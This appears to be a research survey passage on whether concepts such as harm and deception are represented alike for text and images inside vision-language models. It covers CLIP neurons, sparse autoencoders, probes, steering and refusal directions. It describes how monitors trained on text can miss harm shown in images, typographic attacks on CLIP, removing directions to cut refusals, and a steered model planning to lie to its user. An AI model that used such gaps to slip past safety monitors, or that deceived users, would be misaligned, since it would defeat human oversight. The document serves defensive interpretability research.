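A researcher can separate these failures by giving the model an accurate written description of the scene. If the model now interprets the scene sensibly, it probably misperceived the picture. If it still overlooks the significance of the coat and the man's gaze, the failure is in inference. If people who read the description also disagree about whether the man is a thief or a husband, the picture doesn't contain the answer, and the researcher needs other evidence, such as a video of the woman asking him for the tickets.

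## Do the same internal features respond to a concept in text and in images?

A model might correctly report that a man in a photograph is stealing a purse, yet represent that theft differently from one described in a police report. Users would see correct answers, but a monitor trained to detect theft from the model's activations on text could miss the theft in the photograph. Researchers test for a shared representation by looking for neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that respond to the same concept in both words and pictures.

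### Neurons in CLIP that respond to words and pictures

In 2005, neuroscientists reported that single cells in the human brain can respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP, the model that matches whole images with whole captions. A neuron here is one entry of an activation, so researchers can find one without a probe or an SAE. They looked at the images that activated each neuron most. One neuron responded to photographs and comic-book drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons from a late layer, they could interpret 76%, while 18% responded to several apparently unrelated things.

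The researchers list a family of neurons for abstract concepts, but they examined emotions most closely, and CLIP has dozens of neurons for these. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". A surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to startled faces, even when most of the face is covered. Other neurons respond to settings. The creativity neuron, for example, responds to art studios. Some neurons that mainly represent something else also help represent an emotion. A prison neuron helps represent "persecuted", and a question mark neuron helps represent "curious".

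All these neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, and they respond to words that the encoder has learned to read in pictures. A sentence that a user types goes through a separate text encoder and never reaches the happiness neuron. The neurons therefore connect pictures that show a concept with pictures that contain words for it, which is less than the name "multimodal" suggests.

Because these neurons also respond to written words, text in an image can easily make CLIP misclassify it. OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. A violence detector built on such a neuron might flag a poster against violence because the word appears on it.

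Goh and colleagues compare the neurons to topics, because each responds to a subject and to whatever people associate with it. They warn that the emotion neurons respond to cues, which may not match what the person in the picture feels. This possible mismatch matters more for deception than for happiness, because a deceiver tries to appear honest.

The lack of a neuron for a concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information lies along a direction that involves many neurons, or in a more complicated pattern. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find such directions.

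### Features learned from text that respond to pictures

The study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues gives better evidence that the same features respond to text and images. Although the SAEs were trained only on text, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, and the features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure respond to matching images.

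Two safety-related features also respond to both text and images. A feature for security flaws in computer code responds to pictures of people bypassing security measures. A feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) responds to pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that record what someone types), and jewellery with a hidden USB drive.

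The backdoor pictures are especially interesting because a necklace and a line of code share no visible property. In both cases somebody has concealed a means of access, which is close to deception. The keylogger advertisements are less convincing because they probably contain writing, and a model could respond to the word "keylogger" without recognising anything secretive in the picture.

However, Templeton and colleagues present these pictures as examples and do not report how often the features respond to images of their concepts. Suppose someone collected 200 pictures of concealed devices without knowing whether the feature responded to them, and it was active for 30. A monitor based on the feature would miss 85% of the devices, even though the 30 successes would supply plenty of impressive examples. The rate on ordinary pictures matters too, because a feature that also responded to every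 necklace would be useless for detecting concealed devices.

For text, the researchers did measure how well four features matched their labels. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 texts that activated each feature, and the texts that strongly activated a feature fitted its label well. The researchers found it harder to measure sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present, because unbiased examples of a concept are difficult to collect and a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests. They add that sensitivity is harder to measure for more abstract features.

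In a basic sensitivity check, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one when the model read the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge, in each of several languages. A similar check for deception would be much less informative, because a feature could respond to the opening of an encyclopaedia article on deception and still miss an engineer's report that leaves out a failed test.

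Templeton and colleagues use only text examples to illustrate their features for manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy. Holding the secrecy feature at a high value made the model plan to lie to the user, so the feature can affect behaviour. But this doesn't show whether a picture of someone keeping a secret would activate the feature.

Even in text, the feature relevant to deception may have a different label. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although it can't forget on request. Among the features active just before this answer was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers raised its value, the model gave the word and replied that it couldn't forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

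Features for a concept are harder to find with images because some features are strongly active for many images regardless of their content. To find features specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers removed every feature that was also active for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift, and the bridge feature then ranked first. Almost any other photograph would work as a comparison for a bridge, but a picture of deception needs a comparison that shows the same objects without the deception. For a picture of a necklace with a USB drive hidden inside, that could be the same necklace without the drive.

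The dictionary is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appear often in the training text are more likely to get their own feature. If a search finds no feature that responds to deceptive pictures, the model may still represent deception through a combination of other features.

### Mostly separate features in LLaVA-NeXT

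Because Templeton and colleagues trained only on text, they could not find features that respond to pictures alone. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both text and image activations from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, which, like LLaVA, feeds image tokens to a language model. They trained a separate SAE at each of five layers, using data from 1.2 million captioned images.

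They then asked experts to interpret a sample of features. For each feature, an expert looked at images that activated it to different degrees and described what they had in common, then did the same for text. The feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. For example, a feature that responded to pictures of boots and sentences about boots would count, but one that responded to pictures of boots and past-tense verbs would not.

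The researchers conclude that the model represents text and images quite separately, but less so in deeper layers. The proportions of multimodal SAE features and multimodal neurons both rose with depth, so the SAE alone can't have produced the trend.

The model seems to use its image tokens mainly in earlier layers, which complicates reading shared concepts from late ones. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at an early layer, the model's descriptions became incoherent. Doing so after layer 12 barely affected their coherence, probably because the model had by then copied the relevant information from the image tokens into the text tokens.

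The test is weaker than it looks because "coherent" here means roughly that the description is grammatical and makes sense as language, so a fluent description of the wrong picture would score well. But adding vectors to the image tokens also had less effect in later layers, which supports the same explanation.

A monitor could therefore detect a shared feature in the late image tokens that no longer affects the answer. Reading the text tokens at those layers might work better, since they influence what the model writes next. But if the model copies only what the question requires into the text tokens, they may contain nothing about a theft in the background when a user asks what colour the train is.

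### Separate but linked features in CLIP

CLIP might seem the likeliest place to find shared features, since its training pushes each image vector towards the vector of its caption. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested this in CLIP and three other models: SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They trained SAEs on 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They then gave each feature a modality score:

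modality score = average activity on images / (average activity on images + average activity on text)

A feature scores 1 if it responds only to images, 0 if it responds only to text, and 0.5 if it responds equally to both. A feature with an average activity of 0.6 on images and 0.2 on text scores 0.75. In all four models, scores clustered at 0 and 1, and nearly all the activity came from features that respond almost exclusively to one modality.

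CLIP's training allows an image and its caption to have quite different representations, because it only requires the image to be more similar to its own caption than to others. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues) reports that the average similarity in CLIP is 0.283 between a picture and the name of what it shows, and 0.185 between a picture and a random name. That difference is enough to choose the right label, but even the matching pairs are far from identical.

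To explain how separate features can still match pictures with captions, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the bridge score. For an image feature i and a text feature j,

bridge score = average of (activity of i on an image × activity of j on its caption) × cosine similarity of the two features' directions

If a photograph activates a surfboard feature at 0.8 and its caption activates a feature for riding waves at 0.5, the product is 0.4. If the product also averages 0.4 over all image-caption pairs and the two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the bridge score is 0.2. The score is zero if the two features are never active for the same pair or if their directions are at right angles. In the models, a visual feature such as the one for surfboards often had high scores with a group of text features for related descriptions.

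This measure favours common concepts. Two features for deceit could match perfectly whenever deceit appears, but if it appears in one captioned photograph in 10,000, their average product will be tiny. COCO's captions also mostly describe what is visible, so they would rarely activate a text feature for deceit.

Some of the separation may come from the SAE. An SAE discards weak scores to keep its description short. Suppose it keeps only scores above 0.5, and pictures of dogs score 0.55 on a dog feature while sentences about dogs score 0.45. The feature will then be active only for the pictures, even though the sentences scored nearly as high.

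Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for signs that images and text share features by testing how well each feature's direction distinguishes the two. Many directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, so those features don't simply encode whether the input is a picture. The researchers take this as a sign that the directions may encode meaning shared by images and text.

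Accuracy could also be this low because few of the inputs contain the concept. For example, in a set of 100 images and 100 captions, a direction might score high only on the two images that show a dog. The best cut-off would classify those two as images and everything else as text, which is right for 102 of the 200 inputs, or 51%. The direction would look neutral between images and text, even though it doesn't respond to captions about dogs. A more direct test would compare the scores of dog pictures with those of dog captions.

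The method has trouble with rare concepts in general. The researchers trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 vectors from different random starting points. The 512 most active features, out of 4,096, accounted for about 99% of the activity and were nearly the same in each run, with an average similarity of 0.92. Across all features, the average similarity was only 0.16. The features that varied between runs included some for sensible but rare concepts, such as yaks. A feature for deceit would presumably also be rare, so whether it was shared between text and images could depend on the random starting point.

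### How the findings fit together

The three studies define a shared feature differently, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. For example, a dog feature with an average activity of 0.95 on images and 0.05 on text would have a modality score of 0.95, so Papadimitriou and colleagues would class it as an image feature. But if the few sentences that activate it are about dogs, a rater in the study by Rajaram and colleagues would call it multimodal, because raters looked at images and text separately. Templeton and colleagues could have used it as an example of a feature that responds to both.

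The models also differ. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, while LLaVA-NeXT processes both in one language model, where representations have more opportunity to merge. Claude 3 Sonnet is much larger than the version of LLaVA-NeXT that Rajaram and colleagues studied, and Anthropic hasn't published its design. Claude 3 Sonnet may have more shared features, but the selected examples can't establish that.

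A monitor trained on text can work on images even if no feature is fully shared, as long as the relevant directions are close enough. If a threat in text moves an activation 10 units along the direction a probe measures, a probe that flags threats at a score of 7 will catch it. But if a threat in an image moves the activation 10 units along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the first, the probe's score rises by only 6 and it misses the threat.

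In CLIP and SigLIP, image activations resemble each other more than they resemble text activations, whatever the images show. If this difference alone adds 5 to every picture's score, the probe will now detect the threatening picture, at 11, but it will also raise the alarm for a harmless picture that moves only 2 units in the direction of threat. The AUC on pictures would stay the same, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so a good AUC doesn't show that the alarm threshold works for pictures. An operator would need at least some labelled pictures to choose a new threshold.

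### Editing what a model reports about a picture

A feature can respond to a picture without the model using that feature. Rajaram and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-NeXT uses the features that respond to classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They first found that linear probes on the model's image tokens identified the class about as well as classifiers trained on the output of specialised image models. For pairs of classes, they then subtracted the average activation for one class from the average for the other, and added the difference to every image token of a new picture.

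The edits changed the model's descriptions in sensible ways. When the researchers pushed a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. For a picture of two lions, it described two people in lion costumes at a moderate edit strength and two people with backpacks, the target class, at a higher one. About 20 SAE features were enough to reproduce most of the effect of such a vector.

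Pach and colleagues made their changes earlier, in the CLIP image encoder that supplies LLaVA with its image tokens. When they gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem, raising a pencil feature made the poem mention qualities of pencils and eventually pencils themselves. Lowering features for knives and laptops removed those objects from descriptions of photographs that showed them.

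They tested 100 features this way and compared them with vectors made by subtracting average activations. Another model judged the answers.

| | SAE feature | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appeared in the answer | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Concept disappeared from the answer | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated concept remained | 81.4% | 38.7% |
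| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

Editing the SAE features had fewer unintended effects, but it achieved both goals only about half the time. Some features were also less specific than their labels. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues suggest using such edits to filter harmful content before it reaches the language model, which should be easier for an object such as a knife than for an intention to use it.

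These experiments show that features in the image tokens or the image encoder can influence what a model writes. They provide little evidence about whether text and images share features, because the edits started from images. Pach and colleagues trained their SAE on images alone. Rajaram and colleagues trained theirs on text as well, but they chose the 20 or so features to match a vector derived from images. To test whether a model uses the same representation for text and images, a researcher has to take a vector from text and apply it to an image.

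### Can a vector from text change how a model handles a picture?

Rajaram and colleagues tried to change how LLaVA-NeXT describes images by adding vectors derived from text to the image tokens. They made one kind of vector from the weights the model uses to choose its output words, and another from its activations for the class names. Neither kind changed the descriptions more effectively than random vectors did, while vectors derived from images worked well. The researchers had expected this because text-like features appear in the image tokens mainly at later layers, which the model hardly uses to describe a picture.

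*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports the opposite for two other models, PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3. The researchers wrote 20 sentences for each of four kinds of concept: counting, spatial relations, attributes such as colour, and entities such as dogs. In "There are three apples", for example, "three" is the word that carries the concept of counting. In their simplest method, they gave the sentences to the text model from which the VLM was built and computed

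vector = average activation of the concept words − average activation of the other words

Adding the counting vector raised Idefics3's accuracy on a test of counting objects in pictures from 59.8% to 94.0%. Vectors for spatial relations raised accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points on a test of whether one household object is on, under or beside another. Across five tests, the simplest method raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with only 1.0 for written instructions to pay attention to the relevant aspect of the picture.

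The gains are large for so little text, but they aren't clear evidence that the models represent numbers the same way in text and images. The same counting vector helped with every picture, whether it showed three objects or seven, so the vector can't have supplied the answers. It probably made the model use a counting ability it already had, as the researchers suggest. For each test, they also chose whether to add the vector to the image tokens, the text tokens or both. If a vector worked best when added to the words of the question, it may not have changed the representation of the picture.

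A demonstration with colour comes closer to showing shared content. The researchers added a "red" vector from a text model to PaliGemma 2's image tokens for a yellow-orange picture. At a moderate strength the model called the picture orange, and at a high strength it called it red. The intermediate answer suggests that the vector combined with the colour information from the picture. However, the vector might only have made colour words closer to "red" more likely in the answer. A stronger test would ask a question that depends on the colour without naming it, such as whether a tomato in the picture is ripe.

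The two studies could both be right about their own models. An experiment that blocked attention to the image tokens from a given layer onwards indicated that the smaller PaliGemma 2 model relies on them between layers 5 and 20. In LLaVA-NeXT, they mattered little after layer 12. If text and image representations become similar at around layer 15, for example, a vector derived from text and added there would take effect while PaliGemma 2 was still using the image tokens, but after LLaVA-NeXT had mostly stopped using them. The studies also had different aims, and it may be easier to make a model count than to make it describe a lion as a backpack. In addition, the successful study used several hundred practice questions to search for the best layer and strength.

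Neither study tested deception, intent or harm. If a text vector for "deceive" made a model more suspicious of every photograph, the effect would resemble the counting result, and the vector would be a poor basis for a detector. Showing that the vector has the same meaning for images would require it to change how the model interprets an ambiguous scene in a specific way. For example, it might lead the model to see the hand in the bag as a thief's without also making it see a handshake as sinister.

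### The missing comparison between abstract and concrete features

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues come closest to sorting a VLM's features by type. They trained an SAE with about 131,000 features on an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model, and had a larger VLM label each feature from the five images that activated it most. Another model used these labels to sort a sample of 5,000 features into scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, with no category for abstract concepts.

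Their method also makes abstract features hard to recognise. To check a label such as "railway tracks", the researchers used software to outline the tracks in each picture, then measured how much the outlined area overlapped with the area that activated the feature. This check doesn't work for an intention, which has no outline to draw. A feature for danger might respond to a flame in one picture and a cliff edge in another, and the labelling model, which was told to look for what the highlighted areas have in common, might find nothing.

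Pach and colleagues' measure of whether a feature has a single meaning has a similar bias. It averages the similarity between the images that activate a feature, with more weight on those that activate it strongly. If three pictures of bananas activate a feature equally and each pair has a similarity of 0.9, the feature scores 0.9. A feature that responds equally to pictures of a forged signature, a hidden camera and a false odometer might score 0.1, although all three are examples of deception. People agreed with the measure 83% of the time, but they were judging sets of pictures, and sets that look alike are easier to recognise as one concept.

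Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe two features that respond to more than visible things. One responds to smiling emojis and celebrations. When the researchers held this feature at a high value and asked the model how it felt about a cheerful picture, it answered "happiness" instead of saying that it has no feelings. The other responds to pictures of people eating and to the written word "hungry". Raising its value turned a story about Alice and Bob into one about a greedy man who wanted as much money as possible.

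This could mean that the model connects eating to the abstract idea of greed, but the evidence is one story from one feature. "Hungry", "greedy" and "money" are also closely related in ordinary text, so the language model could have learned the connection from text alone. In a broader test, the researchers raised 100 object features one at a time while showing the model a plain white picture, and only 11 changed its answer. Because most object features failed this test, a few successes with emotions can't establish how reliable abstract features are.

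Apart from work on refusal and harm directions, which concerns how models respond to dangerous requests, none of the studies described here compares how well abstract and concrete features carry over from text to images. There is clear evidence of features that respond to bridges in both text and images, and suggestive evidence of the same for backdoors, but no common measure covers both. The central question about grounding therefore remains open at the level of features.

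For a direct comparison, researchers could first use text to choose features that distinguish sentences about knives from similar sentences without them, and sentences about honest sales from sentences about dishonest ones. They would then test the same features on pairs of pictures that differ in the concept but are otherwise as similar as possible, with no revealing words in the image. The two concepts should also be about equally common in the training data, since common concepts are more likely to have a stable feature.

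Suppose the knife feature reached an AUC of 0.95 on pictures and the deception feature only 0.55. The model might represent visible deception along a different direction, or fail to recognise it at all. Training a new probe on the pictures would help decide between these explanations. If the new probe reached 0.90 on pictures it wasn't trained on, the activations would contain the information in a form that the text feature misses, and a monitor would need training on images. If it also reached only 0.55, the researchers would have to check whether people can tell the honest sales from the dishonest ones in those pictures.

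## Does harm shown in a picture register inside the model like harm described in text?

Harm is the easiest safety concept to compare across text and images. Burns and guns are visible, and because companies train models to refuse harmful requests, researchers can study a model's behaviour together with its activations. Much of this research began with the practical problem that a VLM may refuse a request when the text describes something dangerous but answer when the danger is in the picture. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% when the image did.

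### Recognising harm, judging a request and refusing

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a hand badly cut by a kitchen knife and asks how to bandage it. The model should recognise the harm, judge the request harmless and answer it. If another user sends a photograph of a neighbour's front door and asks when the house is likely to be empty, the picture shows no harm, but the request may well be harmful. A model can also judge a request correctly and still wrongly answer or refuse it.

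Studies often compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. A difference in activations could then come from the subject of the request, the model's judgment that the request is harmful, or the refusal that follows.

Research on text models suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate steps. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, have a cosine similarity of 0.16, so they are almost at right angles. *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity changes from layer to layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions diverge most in late layers. Researchers usually look for the harm direction at the end of the user's instruction, and for the refusal direction at the tokens between the instruction and the answer.

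A VLM can fail at any of these steps. The study of Qwen3-VL-8B examined 200 unsafe answers to requests whose wording was harmless. In 37% of them, the model seemed to have overlooked the dangerous thing in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that thing but not to the danger, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving advice on changing its parts. A model can recognize a gun without mentioning it, so recognition may have failed in fewer than 37% of the cases.

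### Computing a harm direction

The usual way to find a harm direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = average activation on harmful inputs − average activation on harmless inputs

Suppose activations have two entries. Two harmful requests have activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), which average (5, 2). Two harmless requests have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The harm direction is the difference between these averages, v = (3, 0), so only the first entry matters. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, a request counts as harmful if its first entry is above 3.5.

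Now suppose that moving the dangerous part of a request from the words into a picture changes the request's activation from (5, 2) to (3, 4). The shift is (−2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with the harm direction. Only the first entry affects the harm score, and it has fallen below the cut-off, so the request now counts as harmless. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly measures an image's influence on safety as the part of the shift that lies along a refusal direction.

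The meaning of the direction depends on which two groups of inputs are compared. Subtracting answered requests from refused ones gives a refusal direction. But if a model refuses every harmful request in the data and answers every harmless one, the refused requests are also the harmful ones, so the direction could represent either harm or refusal.

### How an image shifts the activations

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured these shifts in two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected safe and unsafe requests with related pictures, then made a text-only version of each by replacing the picture with a caption. They trained linear probes to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

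| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text only | about 90% |
| Text only | Text with images | about 60% |
| Text with images | Text with images | about 65% |

The text-trained probe labelled about 95% of safe requests with images as safe, but also about 70% of unsafe ones. A probe trained on requests with images reached only 65% accuracy, which suggests that images made the difference between safe and unsafe requests harder to detect. If images had only lowered every harm score by the same amount, this second probe could have learned a new cut-off and done well. This may not apply to newer models, since probes on Qwen3-VL-8B did well in the test by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues that paired each of two scenes with each of two requests.

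Zou and colleagues also compared the activation shift caused by the image with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for unsafe requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even a blank image moved activations towards the safe side, so the picture's content can't be the only cause.

The link between the shift and the model's answers is weaker evidence that the model recognises harm than it seems. The researchers took the activations from the last token of the input, just before the answer starts, and they had sorted the requests by whether the model answered them. When the model is about to answer a harmful request that includes an image, its activations may resemble those before it answers a safe text request, whether or not it has recognised the harm.

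The method corrects the shift by subtracting the part that lies along the safety direction. The corrected activation then has exactly the same position along that direction as the caption's activation. Replacing the picture's harm score with the caption's in this way can make answers safer without improving how the model represents harm in the picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method reduced the share of harmful answers to requests with generated pictures from 45.4% to 38.0%.

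Attaching an image can make a model more or less cautious, depending on the model. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that images made four commercially hosted models refuse more often but lowered refusals by 33 percentage points in Pixtral 12B. Refusals rose in Qwen3-VL-8B, another open model served in the same way as Pixtral. These are changes in behaviour, and the hosted services also moderate content, so the cause may lie partly outside the models. Still, a correction that works for one model could make another worse.

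### Does harm in a picture lead to refusal?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the effects of the question and the picture in ten VLMs. It starts with 472 harmful intents and combines three types of question with eight image conditions. The table shows the refusal rates of six of the models, in percent. The neutral question asks about whatever activity the picture shows.

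| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful text in picture | Unrelated safe question, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 5.5 |
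| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 3.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text, partly because models rarely refused safe questions paired with harmful pictures. But refusing a safe question because of an unrelated picture would be a mistake, so those low refusal rates are mostly appropriate. With the neutral question, which is a better test, Qwen3.5-9B refused harmful pictures almost as often as harmful text, while GLM-4.1V refused them far less often than harmful text. All ten models refused more often when the picture contained harmful text. Some of that difference may come from ambiguity, since white powder in a photograph could be flour, while a written request can name the drug.

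The researchers then looked for individual neurons that cause refusal. For each candidate, they replaced its activity on harmful requests with its average on safe ones and checked whether refusal became less likely. They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model using text, but at most nine using pictures. Replacing the activity of all the neurons found using text also lowered the refusal rate for harmful pictures paired with the neutral question, by about 20 percentage points on average.

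Refusals of harmful pictures therefore depend partly on the same neurons as refusals of harmful text. But the search selected neurons by whether the model refused, so those neurons may play little part in recognising harm. A model could recognise a wound in a picture and a threat in a sentence by different means and still use the same neurons to refuse both.

Li and colleagues also report that about five directions in the activations capture safety in text, while capturing it in images takes at least 50. They removed the directions that best separated harmful from safe inputs, and compared this with removing random directions. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points.

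| Directions removed | Text: harm directions | Text: random | Images: harm directions | Images: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

These figures don't support the conclusion well. After subtracting the effect of random directions, removing a single image direction lowers refusals by 25 points and removing 50 lowers them by 28, so nearly all of the effect beyond chance comes from the first direction. Removing the text directions hardly affected refusal, so those results provide little evidence about how concentrated safety is in text.

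### Adding a signal from text

The study of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B paired each unsafe picture with two versions of a request that had the same intent, one that named the harm and one that used harmless wording. In a middle layer, the two versions were close along an axis for their content but far apart along an axis for refusal. The models seem to have encoded similar content in both cases but linked it to refusal mainly when the words named the harm.

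*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes this to a lack of attention to the dangerous parts of the picture. In the layers that most affect refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to text, while the harmful parts of a picture received only 3.0% of the attention given to the image. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a picture usually has many more tokens than a short question. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word in a six-word question would receive 16.7% of the text attention, and a bag of drugs filling 3% of a picture would receive 3% of the image attention.

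The researchers also tested whether a signal from text could make the models refuse dangerous requests with pictures. They computed

vector = average activation on refused harmful text − average activation on risky picture requests that the model answered

Adding this vector made the models more likely to refuse risky picture requests, and usually ordinary questions about pictures too. But at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma 3, just before the layers that most affect refusal, the increase was much larger for the risky requests.

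Every input received the same vector, so this difference must come from the inputs. The models' activations for risky requests already contained something that could combine with the vector to produce a refusal. That may have been information about danger, but the ordinary questions also differed in subject and wording. A better comparison would use harmless requests about the same objects, such as how to store a kitchen knife safely.

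### A refusal direction without any harm

Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three VLMs ordinary questions about photographs and told them not to answer if they were uncertain or the answer wasn't visible. They then computed a refusal direction from activations at the first generated token, subtracting the average for answers from the average for abstentions.

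Abstentions and answers separated strongly along this direction in Qwen3-VL-8B, less strongly in LLaVA-v1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision. The experiment contained no harmful requests, so this result concerns how the models represent abstaining and doesn't show that Qwen represents harm more clearly than Phi does. A harm monitor that used this direction in Qwen could give a false alarm when the model declines to guess the colour of a blurry car.

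The direction affects behaviour despite its poor separation. Subtracting it from Phi's activations reduced abstentions from 44% to 33% on a general test of questions about pictures, and from 36% to 10% on POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is present.

Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models often still have the visual information they need when they abstain. The results of subtracting the direction support this in some cases. On POPE, for example, Phi's correct answers rose from 55% to 85%. But Qwen's abstentions on the same test fell from 56% to 1%, while its correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. These additional answers were about as accurate as random guesses, so many of Qwen's abstentions had probably been sensible.

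They also found that replacing a photograph with a corrupted version changed the score of the first word of an abstention, which may simply be "not" or "sorry". This shows that the picture influenced the decision to abstain, but not that the model knew the answer, because a model could abstain when the picture is unclear.

### Comparing matched requests

Like a probe, a difference of averages picks up anything that separates the two groups, including their topics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields*, reduce this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that has nearly the same topic, wording and visual context. For a pair with activations b (harmless) and q (harmful), they calculate the midpoint m = (b + q)/2 and the difference a = q − b. A new request with activation z gets the score

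score = 2(z − m)·a / |a|²

The harmless member of the pair scores −1, the midpoint 0 and the harmful member +1. For example, if b = (1, 1) and q = (3, 2), then m = (2, 1.5), a = (2, 1) and |a|² = 5. A request at z = (3, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, −0.5), so its score is 2 × 1.5 / 5 = 0.6, which is closer to the harmful end. Requests can also score below −1 or above +1.

The method combines the directions of nearby pairs. It separately measures how close the new request is to known harmless examples, because a request can be unlike anything in the collection without being harmful. A point that is far from b and q, and equally far from each, scores 0, which gives very little evidence about whether the request is dangerous.

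Wang and colleagues tested how much it matters to match each pair with its own direction, using 770 inputs to a Qwen model. The AUC was 0.94 with the correct directions and fell to 0.77 when they kept each pair's midpoint but used another pair's direction. The change from harmless to harmful therefore seems to depend on context, so a single harm direction for all requests would miss some of it.

The full screening system had an AUC of 0.88 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.93 on InternVL3-8B, across five collections of attacks. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless inputs, it caught 61% of the attacks on Qwen and 75% on InternVL. The system then has the model review its answers to flagged requests, so a false alarm doesn't automatically lead to a refusal.

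These pairs differ in what the user asks the model to help with, while the picture's role stays as similar as possible. They therefore test judgment of the request more than recognition of harm in the picture. Testing recognition would require keeping the same words and changing the picture, for example from a worker standing beside a machine to one with a hand inside it.

### When harm becomes a list of dangerous objects

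A robot that misjudges harm can cause an injury. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety method for models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. A vision-language model first lists the things in each scene that matter for the task, such as bowls, knives and gasoline. The prompt for this step allows short phrases like "lit stove" but excludes "vague abstract concepts".

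A language model then writes sentences about each item and rates how dangerous the item is to a robot's surroundings, from 0 to 1. The researchers give it reference scores of 0.02 for a paper towel, 0.30 for a fork, 0.65 for scissors and 0.85 for a bleach bottle. They run the robot's model on each item's sentences and use the main direction in which its activations vary as that item's direction.

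While the robot works, the method represents the current activation as a combination of a few items and computes

danger = sum over harmful items of (danger rating × strength of the item in the activation)

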